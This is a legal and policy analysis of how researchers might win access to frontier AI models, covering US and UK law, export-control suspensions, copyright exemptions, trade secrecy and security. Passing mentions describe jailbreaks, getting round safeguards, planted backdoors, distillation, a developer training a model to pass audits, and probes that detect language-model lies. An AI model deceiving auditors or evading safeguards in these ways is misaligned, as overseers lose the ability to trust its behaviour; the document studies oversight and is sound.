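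If passed, the bill could also remove state protections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duty on developers. Little would change for researchers who have been refused access, since the state laws don't give them access.

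### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

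The reported terms do not specify who appoints the auditor, whether the auditor can test models or only read documents, or how much it may publish. They also mention no role for researchers whom a company has refused access. Each signatory can decide these points for itself. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its November agreements, but chose the evaluators itself.

A researcher could not sue a company for ignoring the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public pledge as deception, but the researcher could only ask the commission to investigate.

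The Accord is separate from the framework that supports Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which the government gets priority access to new models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish that framework. Researchers cannot base a complaint on the framework's terms while the government keeps them confidential.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

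The best American template for a researcher's right of access is a social media bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version, S. 3292, on 1 December 2025. It remains in committee and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

Under the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a researcher would apply to the National Science Foundation, which would approve researchers and projects in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission. Approved researchers could then obtain certain data from large platforms, with privacy protections (PolicySoup, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*). The main difference from an audit is that the platform would not choose the researcher or the topic.

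According to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, applicants would have to work at an American university or non-profit and have a non-commercial project in the public interest, so unaffiliated researchers could not apply. An eligible researcher rejected by the Foundation could normally challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless the final law excluded or limited that review.

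Senators Coons and Cassidy's social media transparency bill probably would not cover a company that only develops AI models. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) presents the bill as a way to study the effects of social media companies. The version that Coons introduced in 2023 defined a platform largely by whether users could see and interact with content made by other users. If that definition still applies, it would not cover ordinary conversations with Claude or ChatGPT.

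The bill would apply more readily to companies that run both social networks and AI laboratories, such as Meta. A researcher might obtain data on how often Facebook users saw AI-generated posts, but not the activations of the model that wrote them. The bill excludes direct messages, which suggests that its sponsors would be reluctant to open private chatbot conversations to researchers even if they extended it to AI services. Congress could copy the procedure for AI, with the Foundation approving experiments instead of requests for data, but it would need to write new rules on security and computing power. Developers would probably challenge such a law on free speech grounds.

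### The United Kingdom's power to make access rules

Section 154A of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. "Independent" means only that the researcher is not working on behalf of a service covered by the Act, so the regulations could give access to journalists and unaffiliated individuals as well as universities.

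The power took full effect in August 2025, but researchers cannot use it until the regulations exist. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, said the government had not yet published a consultation on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). She said officials were still designing the framework with researchers, companies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the first regulations. No regulations have been reported since. The Act provides only that the Secretary of State "may" make them, so a researcher would struggle to persuade a court to order the Secretary of State to do so.

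Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, published in July 2025, set out three options. The government could clarify existing law, create new duties enforced by a regulator, or appoint an independent intermediary to manage access. Clarifying the law would mainly help companies that wanted to share data but feared breaking privacy rules. Only the other two options would do much to help a researcher facing an unwilling company.

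#### Whether the rules could cover chatbots

Section 154A of the Online Safety Act covers "regulated services", which include those that let users share content with one another and those that search the web. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not connect users with one another, search several websites or databases, or generate pornography. ChatGPT's web search therefore probably brings at least part of the service within the Act.

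Britain could cover more chatbots this way than the EU does under the DSA, because its definition of a search service does not require designation based on size. Smaller chatbots that search the web could therefore also qualify. Ministers could still limit the regulations to particular kinds of service.

Ministers could also extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots that do not search. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a new section 216A, which lets ministers extend the Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI services to commit serious offences. Using that power would not automatically give researchers access, because ministers might impose safety duties on a chatbot without making it a regulated service for the purposes of section 154A, and they would still need to make the access regulations.

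Even full coverage would not guarantee access to a model. Section 154A concerns "information" about "online safety matters" and does not specify whether this includes a model's activations. A team studying whether ChatGPT helps fraudsters could plausibly request logs, with personal details removed, or OpenAI's own test results. It would be harder for the team to show that a right to information includes running new experiments on the model.

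#### Enforcement and appeals

Ministers could use the regulations to give researchers a complete procedure for seeking access. Suppose a team in Leeds wants records of how often ChatGPT's search answers sent teenagers to sites promoting self-harm. The regulations could let the team apply to Ofcom, which would decide on published grounds and, if it approved the request, send OpenAI a "researcher access notice". The regulations could also allow inspections, set fines for disobeying a notice, and let the team appeal if Ofcom refused.

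That appeal would come close to what a refused researcher needs, because a body other than OpenAI or Ofcom could hear it. But Parliament allowed ministers to create appeals without requiring them to. Ministers could give a right of appeal to companies but not to researchers, or to nobody. Without one, the team could only seek judicial review of Ofcom's decision.

On 30 October 2026 the Divisional Court in London dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports that the court left Ofcom to decide what information it needed, provided the decision was rational. The judges assessed proportionality for themselves, but the companies had not shown how much work the demands added to their existing duties. OpenAI might face the same difficulty if it objected only in general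 terms that researcher access would be expensive.

The comparison has limits, because the court was reviewing demands Ofcom made to regulate the companies. Smart Data Research UK (2026) points out that Ofcom's powers to make such demands are not designed to give independent researchers systematic access. A judge might be more sceptical of a notice requiring a company to give confidential records to a university, particularly if the university had weak security. Until ministers make the regulations, the Leeds team can suggest questions to Ofcom but cannot require it to put them to OpenAI.

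## Refusals and exemptions decided by public bodies

When a government causes a refusal, the researcher may have a public decision to challenge. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally lets a court set aside an agency action that was arbitrary, exceeded the agency's powers or ignored a required procedure. American officials restricted access to several frontier models in 2026, but they acted either under a law that excludes this kind of review or through requests that companies could in theory decline.

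### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026. It covered all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, but not American users. Anthropic could not reliably separate the two groups, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them.

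According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's more alarming version, quoting David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Because the letter lacked specifics, a researcher could not have used it to check either account.

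The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

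The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he ended the licence requirement for both models four days later. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW. Researchers who had lost access took no part in these talks, and there were no published criteria that those left off the June list could meet to join it.

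### What a researcher could argue in court

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's work under it from most of the APA, including the sections on judicial review (Civic Source, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*). A researcher therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the evidence for the suspension was too weak. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, called a similar exemption in an earlier export control law unnecessary and recommended its repeal. ACUS accepted that exports were a sensitive subject, but thought that courts could review the department's decisions under the APA if Congress took care over the procedure.

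A researcher can still claim that the department acted entirely outside its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its inclusion on a list of businesses that need a licence to receive American goods. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could not sue under the APA and could win only by showing that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court thought the company was unlikely to show this.

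The best argument of this kind is that using a model over the internet is not an export. To apply export controls when a foreigner in the United States sends a prompt to Fable 5, the department has to treat the exchange as a "release" of technology to that person. But the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the same view of remote software. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

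The department could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering, in which someone laboriously reconstructs source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude that version, even though it can be reverse engineered. The comparison is persuasive, but it depends on the department's regulations, and a court applying the *Changji Esquel* test would require a clear breach of the statute. The essay calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain", and an uncertain basis could survive that test.

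The argument is also much stronger for black-box access than for white-box access. A foreign researcher who downloads a model's weights has probably received controlled technology, if the model is subject to export controls at all. Studying activations remotely, without being able to copy the weights, falls between black-box access and downloading the weights.

An American researcher could add a constitutional claim, because the First Amendment protects a right to receive information and courts rarely read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether. A foreign researcher working abroad would have more difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

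Legion, an American litigation-technology company that employs Canadian developers in Canada, raised several of these points when it sued over the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the directive went beyond what the export control statute, an emergency powers law and the APA allow. The APA claim has to overcome the statutory exemption. Legion had a good argument for standing because it was a paying customer that could no longer run its business, and a researcher whose funded experiment stopped halfway could make a similar one.

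No ruling has been reported in Legion's case, and the government can argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements in his letter of 26 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and this would help Legion. But even a ruling in Legion's favour would only prevent the government from blocking Anthropic, and would not oblige Anthropic to serve a particular researcher.

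The department's own procedures offer little more. Before denying an export licence, the department must explain its reasons as far as national security allows and give the applicant 20 days to respond, but the applicant would normally be Anthropic, not the researcher. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a decision of the department's export bureau can appeal within 45 days to the under secretary who runs it. The under secretary in 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

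Anthropic did much better in a dispute that the export control exemption did not cover. After it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge temporarily blocked the label and later called the measures illegal and baseless. A related case is pending before an appeals court. Anthropic was the target of the measures and could afford to contest them in two courts, which few researchers could do.

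### Requests that kept models from the UK institute

Officials limited the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to partners they had approved, and did not need an order to do so. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* dates this to 26 June. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement made the same day by a developer it does not name. The developer said it was starting with a small group of partners "at the government's request", had told the government who they were, and regarded this as a "short-term step" towards wider release.

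In September American officials made a broader request. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that the developers were American and that the government had treated every new frontier model the same way.

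The explanation is hard to reconcile with the institute's own account. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The American authorities may have finished testing Astra first, in which case the policy concerned only the order of testing. A court reviewing a written decision could have asked about this, but there was no such decision because an unnamed official had given the explanation to a reporter.

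It is also unclear whether the government caused every refusal. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute at the start of September. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* notes Bloomberg's report that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

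The institute regained early access through diplomacy. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change the next day and credited conversations around a summit with King Charles III. Asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A university laboratory cannot ask a minister to negotiate for it, so it would have had to look for a legal claim.

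That claim would be difficult to bring. The APA usually allows review only of final action that has legal consequences, and a request that a company may decline probably has none. The researcher could argue that the request was really a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. After the June suspension, a developer had an obvious reason to take an official's request seriously. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with social media companies because the claimants could not show that those contacts had led to the removal of particular posts. A researcher would have to prove that the developer would otherwise have granted access, and the best evidence would be in the developer's private correspondence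 with the government.

### The unpublished White House framework

The administration has since made such requests more formal, but it has not published the rules. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials then choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are powerful enough to be covered.

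The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. A researcher might argue that officials broke this rule if they effectively forced a developer to wait for permission, but could not enforce it in court, because the order's final section bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government. The order allows officials to share their assessments of models with researchers "as appropriate", so a researcher can request them but has no right to receive them.

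Officials had a framework ready by August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), based on people briefed on White House meetings, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the government's review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are secret.

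Advocacy groups from both the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In their letter, published by ARI, the groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but not the framework's standards, requirements and structure. There is no report that the government has since published the framework.

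Suppose a researcher who studies attacks on hospital computer systems wants early access to a covered model. Under the order, partners should help to secure critical infrastructure, so the project seems to fit. The developer replies that it can supply only trusted partners. The researcher doesn't know whether officials rejected their name, whether the developer ever proposed it, or what a successful applicant had to show, so a claim that officials ignored their own criteria would be guesswork. Even if a judge agreed to hear the case, the government could ask to submit its evidence privately or withhold it as a state secret.

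The June directive shows how much a single document can help. Commerce does not normally publish its "is informed" letters, so lawyers at first had to guess the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed the department's power to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction. On 16 June, Bloomberg published the letter, which relied on the rule about military intelligence. Readers could then see that the rule concerned particular countries, while the ban covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. Legion sued a week later.

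### The 2024 copyright rulemaking on AI research

The US Copyright Office has followed a much more open procedure. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Because software is copyrighted, researchers feared that the ban might cover some ways of testing AI models.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Anyone may petition for an exemption, but supporters must show that the ban is preventing, or is likely to prevent in the next three years, lawful uses of a type of work.

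In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The US Copyright Office listed it as a proposed class in October. It invited written evidence from supporters in December, opponents in February 2024 and supporters again in March, then held hearings in April. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that represents security companies, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful behaviour as well as bias. The Justice Department's computer crime section also supported protection for good-faith AI research, while groups representing copyright owners opposed the exemption.

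The Register recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian followed the recommendation. The Register accepted that research into whether AI systems are trustworthy was important. However, the supporters' evidence concerned companies that suspended accounts, limited use or forbade certain tests in their terms of service. The Register found that these problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

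The Register's reasoning is convincing. If a developer closed an exempt researcher's account for asking a chatbot to write phishing emails, the exemption would prevent a claim under section 1201, but the developer could still rely on its contract to keep the account closed. The Register also doubted that some common methods, such as writing prompts to get round a model's safeguards, bypassed an access control. This is some reassurance to researchers, but the Register's opinion does not bind a court.

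This procedure supplied almost everything missing from the framework for trusted partners. The petitioner could read the legal test, answer opponents' evidence and see why the petition failed. Judicial review is also available, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024) that the APA applies to these exemptions. Equipment makers brought that case to challenge an exemption for repairing medical devices, but a refused petitioner could rely on the same ruling. A court would still be unlikely to overturn the AI decision, because the supporters' evidence was mostly about platforms.

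The current exemptions run until October 2027. If the office is following the last cycle's timetable, the period for new petitions closed in about August 2026. It is unclear whether anyone petitioned again for AI research. Researchers can comment on proposed exemptions even if they did not file a petition.

A future petition would be stronger if it concerned a model stored on a device. For example, a researcher who buys a phone with an encrypted model on it might need to break the encryption to test the model for racial bias. The developer cannot stop this work by closing an account, so section 1201 may be the main obstacle. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, but bias is not obviously a security flaw. For a model on the developer's servers, the security exemption requires permission from whoever runs them, which a refused researcher lacks.

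### Freedom of information and judicial review in Britain

Researchers can also ask public bodies for documents about a refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is subject to British freedom of information law. Most American agencies have similar duties, though the president's immediate staff do not.

| Route | What the researcher files | Who decides, and by when | What the researcher can win |
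|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | A request to the agency that holds the records | The agency, normally within 20 working days; then an appeal within the agency, and a federal court | Documents |
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | A request to the department | The department, normally within 20 working days; then an internal review, the Information Commissioner and a tribunal | Documents |
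| UK judicial review | A claim to the High Court, promptly and within three months at most | A judge, with no fixed deadline | Usually an order to take the decision again |

Anyone can make a freedom of information request, including unaffiliated individuals and foreign nationals. The researcher might ask the department for the criteria the institute uses to choose outside partners, or for its correspondence with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1. If the department refuses, it must identify the exemption it relies on and normally explain why it applies. The Information Commissioner, who is independent of the department, can then order disclosure, and the tribunal can reconsider the facts as well as the law. Both can rule only on the release of documents, not on access to a model.

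The exemptions cover much of what a researcher would want. The department can withhold information that it received in confidence if disclosure would give the developer a valid legal claim. It can also withhold information to protect national security, international relations or commercial interests, but it must weigh these against the public interest in disclosure. Information supplied by the intelligence agencies is exempt regardless of the public interest. Researchers have a better chance of obtaining the selection criteria than the correspondence, because the institute wrote the criteria itself.

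American exemptions for classified material and confidential business information would probably protect much of the White House framework. Export control law also exempts licence applications and related information from disclosure unless the department finds that releasing them is in the national interest. But an agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Those parts could include the dates of decisions and the names of the offices involved, which would help a researcher who still needs to prove that the government made the decision.

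Judicial review in Britain would suit a researcher whom the institute itself had rejected. If the institute published a rule that small teams may apply to help test a model, then rejected a two-person laboratory for being too small, the laboratory could argue that the institute had departed from its policy without a good reason. Public bodies defending such claims have a duty of candour under English law, so the institute would have to explain its decision fully to the court even if it had given the laboratory no reasons. In a national security case, the government can ask the court to hear some of the evidence without the laboratory present.

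The laboratory's main difficulty would be getting a useful remedy. The institute has no statutory duty to share models with researchers, and it needs developers' agreement for its own access. A judge could order it to reconsider the laboratory's application, but if the developer allowed only the institute's staff to use the model, the institute could lawfully refuse again for that reason.

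## Secrecy, security and constitutional objections to a right of access

Neither Congress nor Parliament has yet given researchers a working right to study frontier models, and any attempt to do so would face strong objections. Suppose Congress let an approved university team obtain a developer's own safety test results, study a model's activations remotely, and receive written reasons for any refusal. The developer could argue that the law took its trade secrets, exposed its model to theft, forced it to speak, and imposed on a private company duties that the Constitution places only on the government.

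### Trade secrets and evidence of danger

Under American federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses much the same test. Neither definition excludes information about danger, so the same document can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a report that a model can help someone design a virus might describe which changes in training raised its biology scores. Anyone judging whether the next model will be more dangerous would need that description, and a competitor could use it to train a better model.

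xAI defended secrecy in its court challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that companies will not spend heavily on finding good data unless they can hide their sources from rivals. It also argued that only competitors would gain from the details, because consumers care how a model performs. On appeal, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

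The owner of a trade secret keeps it after showing it to someone who must protect it, and developers already share secrets with cloud providers and selected evaluators on those terms. This is a better reply to a secrecy claim than the one from the advocacy group CAIDP, whose web page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. That objection is not decisive, because a company can have a trade secret in its choice of material even when each item is public. The EU directive on trade secrets also leaves room for laws that require disclosure in the public interest, and after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a European court or regulator must weigh a claim of secrecy case by case.

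If a confidentiality agreement lets a team read the virus report but not describe it, the team cannot warn anyone. Developers and evaluators have already disagreed in contract negotiations over what evaluators may publish. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to attach conditions to access, but it is a much stronger objection to publishing a whole report than to letting the team read it.

### When forced disclosure is a taking of property

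The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data in order to sell its pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency disclose much of the data and use it to consider rivals' applications.

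The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing it later could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew from the statute that the agency could disclose safety data. Monsanto submitted more data anyway to get permission to sell its pesticides, and the Court held that disclosing those data would not be a taking. The 1978 rules also barred the agency from knowingly giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide producers. Congress could similarly give university researchers access to frontier models while excluding rival developers.

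The tobacco industry won a similar dispute in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists. A divided federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional taking. Under the lead opinion, letting companies keep selling a lawful product was not enough of a benefit to justify requiring them to give up their recipes.

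Our university team is in a stronger position than Massachusetts was because it would receive the test results in confidence, so the developer could keep most of the results' commercial value. The developer's strongest argument would concern material it created before the law existed, when it had more reason to expect secrecy. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 applies to systems released since January 2022, although California enacted it only in September 2024. A law limited to models trained after its enactment would avoid much of this problem.

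Advance warning might still not defeat a takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can withhold unless growers give up their property. A developer would argue that it also sells an ordinary lawful product. Congress could reply that the most capable models resemble hazardous pesticides more than raisins, and its argument would be stronger if it had first required a licence to sell them. Even if the developer won, the usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so the government might have to pay for the team's access rather than abandon it.

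### Security and the RUSI matrix

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards or sell it to a hostile government, and the developer cannot recall it. Every outside team with access gives thieves more people and computers to target. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The project, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

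The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main means of attack, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Access | Theft of the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Misuse after permission ends |
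|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | Low | High | Not applicable |
| The developer's test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that triggers harmful behaviour later. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models.

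The matrix is better evidence for the university team than its high ratings suggest. It groups reading activations and weights in one row, which is rated high for theft because someone could copy the weights, a risk that remote access reduces. The matrix also rates the access itself, not the extra risk from giving it to one more person. Queries are rated high for getting round safeguards, but if the public can already send the same queries, refusing the team does little to protect the model.

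The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Only one of the incidents used to illustrate the risks began with a developer giving outside researchers access to a model. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak is much weaker evidence against remote access, which Meta had not used, than against giving researchers copies of a model.

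Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each type of harm. To prevent theft, a developer could run the model in a secure environment that blocks exports, review a record of each session, screen the research team and require it to destroy data afterwards. Credentials could expire on the last day of the project. To prevent misuse of what the team learns, the contract could require it to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, while protecting good-faith research from legal claims.

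Some of these safeguards could compromise the research. A developer that reviews every query learns what the team is testing and could train the model to pass. Security screening and approved facilities also cost money, which favours large institutions over a two-person laboratory. The framework makes the developer responsible for the technical controls and both sides jointly responsible for most of the others. The team would still need a third party to decide whether a particular control was necessary.

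The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, accepts that outside assessments are a useful complement to internal testing. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Forum gives them three functions: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplementing its staff's skills. That position supports inviting experts in, but it does not give researchers a claim to access. If the university team offered its skills to study a risk that the developer had overlooked, the developer could answer that it did not need the help.

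#### Users' conversations

Access to a model's logs raises a separate objection, which is users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and have not agreed to let a university read those conversations. When news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement demanded a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the company argued that handing them over would harm users' privacy and that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed.

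The order shows that courts do not treat users' privacy as an absolute bar. But a protective order restricted what the publishers' lawyers could do with the conversations, and a judge could punish them for breaking it. Removing names also does little to protect someone who has described a rare disease and the small town they live in. The privacy objection has little force against the university team's request, because test results and activations from the team's own prompts need not contain anyone else's conversations. It does justify strict limits on what researchers can copy when they study how people use a chatbot.

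### Whether more data can replace deeper access

Secrecy and security matter less if researchers can get the same answer without seeing inside a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published by Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho in November 2026, uses simulated audits to measure how far this is possible. For each of three tasks, they varied how far the auditing network, or probe, could see into the model, how many queries or transcripts it received and its parameter count. They ran every combination 64 times.

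Goyal, Cen and Ho scored the fairness task, which measured how differently a model treated two groups, by the size of the error. They scored the other two tasks, catching a substituted answer and detecting lies, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | More data | A larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
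| Catching a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | Raised the score by about 0.19 in total, from 0.50 |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | Added 0.13 at the first internal layer and 0.01 or less at each later one |

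For the fairness task, a developer could reasonably offer extra queries instead of access to the model's internals. The fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. But no number of queries helped detect the substituted answers when the probe used only the model's final prediction, because a plausible answer to the wrong question looks like any other answer.

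Lie detection fell between the two. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average, one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98. The relative value of data and internal access varied between models, and for Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers. For most of the models, the layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of internal access, so the university team could use these results to narrow its request from all the model's activations to those of that layer.

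A narrower request would not remove every secrecy concern. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could recover one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20, using only information available through the API. OpenAI could therefore argue that even limited technical outputs reveal something about a model's design, though one layer is far from enough to reproduce the model.

The simulations are better evidence about which questions need internal access than about the size of any trade-off. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which never exceeded about 200,000 parameters, so the results do not show what a researcher could do with a large budget for running a frontier model. The probes also learned from examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

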